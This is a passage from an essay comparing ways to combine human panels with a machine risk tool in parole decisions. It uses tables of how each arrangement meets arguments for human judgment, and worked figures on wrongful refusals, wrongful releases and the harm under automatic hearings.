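A state that wants people involved in parole has roughly four options. A panel can decide alone, or it can decide after reading the machine's advice. The machine can decide, with a reviewer who may overturn any ruling, or its decision can be final unless the prisoner appeals to a panel. The table shows how well each option satisfies the arguments for human judgment.

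| Arrangement | Respect | Consideration and reasons | Hearing before an equal | Responsibility and self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides unaided | Yes, if the panel gives the case real thought | Yes, if the panel explains itself | Yes | Yes |
| Human decides with advice | Yes, if the panel reaches its own view | Yes, and the machine may point out facts the panel missed | Yes | Yes, as long as members are willing to disagree |
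| Human can overturn | Only in cases the reviewer studies and endorses | The machine can give reasons, but often nobody stands behind them | In form, since a fellow citizen has the last word | Weakly, and reviewers may lose the skill |
| Human hears appeals | Only for those who appeal | Only for those who appeal | Only for those who appeal | In part, since people decide the disputed cases |

In theory, the best arrangement is for a human panel to decide with a machine's advice, because this keeps everything an unaided panel offers and may reduce its mistakes. But the panel's role can shrink to a power to overturn the machine's decisions, even if the rules don't change. If panel members see the machine's conclusion first and have forty files to finish, the machine is in effect deciding. A state could guard against this by having the machine list relevant facts and doubtful entries without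 recommending an outcome. Green mentions this kind of decision support as a promising direction for research.

The power to overturn a machine's decision probably delivers the least relative to what it appears to promise. It formally satisfies role reversibility and, going by the experiments on hybrid judges, much of the public. But a reviewer who is not required to study the file and meet the prisoner provides very little of the value attributed to human judgment in the other defences.

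Appeals are more honest, because nobody pretends that a person has decided the cases that don't reach the panel. But they put the burden on people who may not know they can appeal, or who have no lawyer. Most of the policies in Green's survey that restrict solely automated decisions give people a right to human intervention only after the decision, when the harm may already have begun. A state could remove the burden by automatically giving a human hearing to everyone the machine refuses.

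The earlier figures illustrate the harm this might do. Of 10,000 prisoners, 8,000 were safe to release and 2,000 were dangerous, and the machine was wrong about 7 percent of each group. It would refuse release to 560 safe prisoners and 1,860 dangerous ones. Suppose a panel then heard all 2,420 cases and, judging independently, was wrong about 12 percent of them.

| Who decides | Wrongly refused | Wrongly released | Total mistakes |
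|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Machine, then a panel for every refusal | about 67 | about 363 | about 430 |
| Panel alone | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |

Automatic hearings would reduce the total number of mistakes, because a prisoner would stay in prison only if both the machine and the panel refused him, but they would more than double the number of dangerous people released. If a wrongful release counts as five years of harm and a wrongful refusal as one, as assumed earlier, the total harm is 1,260 years with the machine alone, about 1,880 with automatic hearings and 2,160 with the panel alone.

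The panel's members might defer to the machine, since they would know it had refused every prisoner who came before them. But they would hear only about a quarter of the prisoners, so the state could give each one about four times as long for the cost of the present hearings. Members would then have more time to reach their own judgment.
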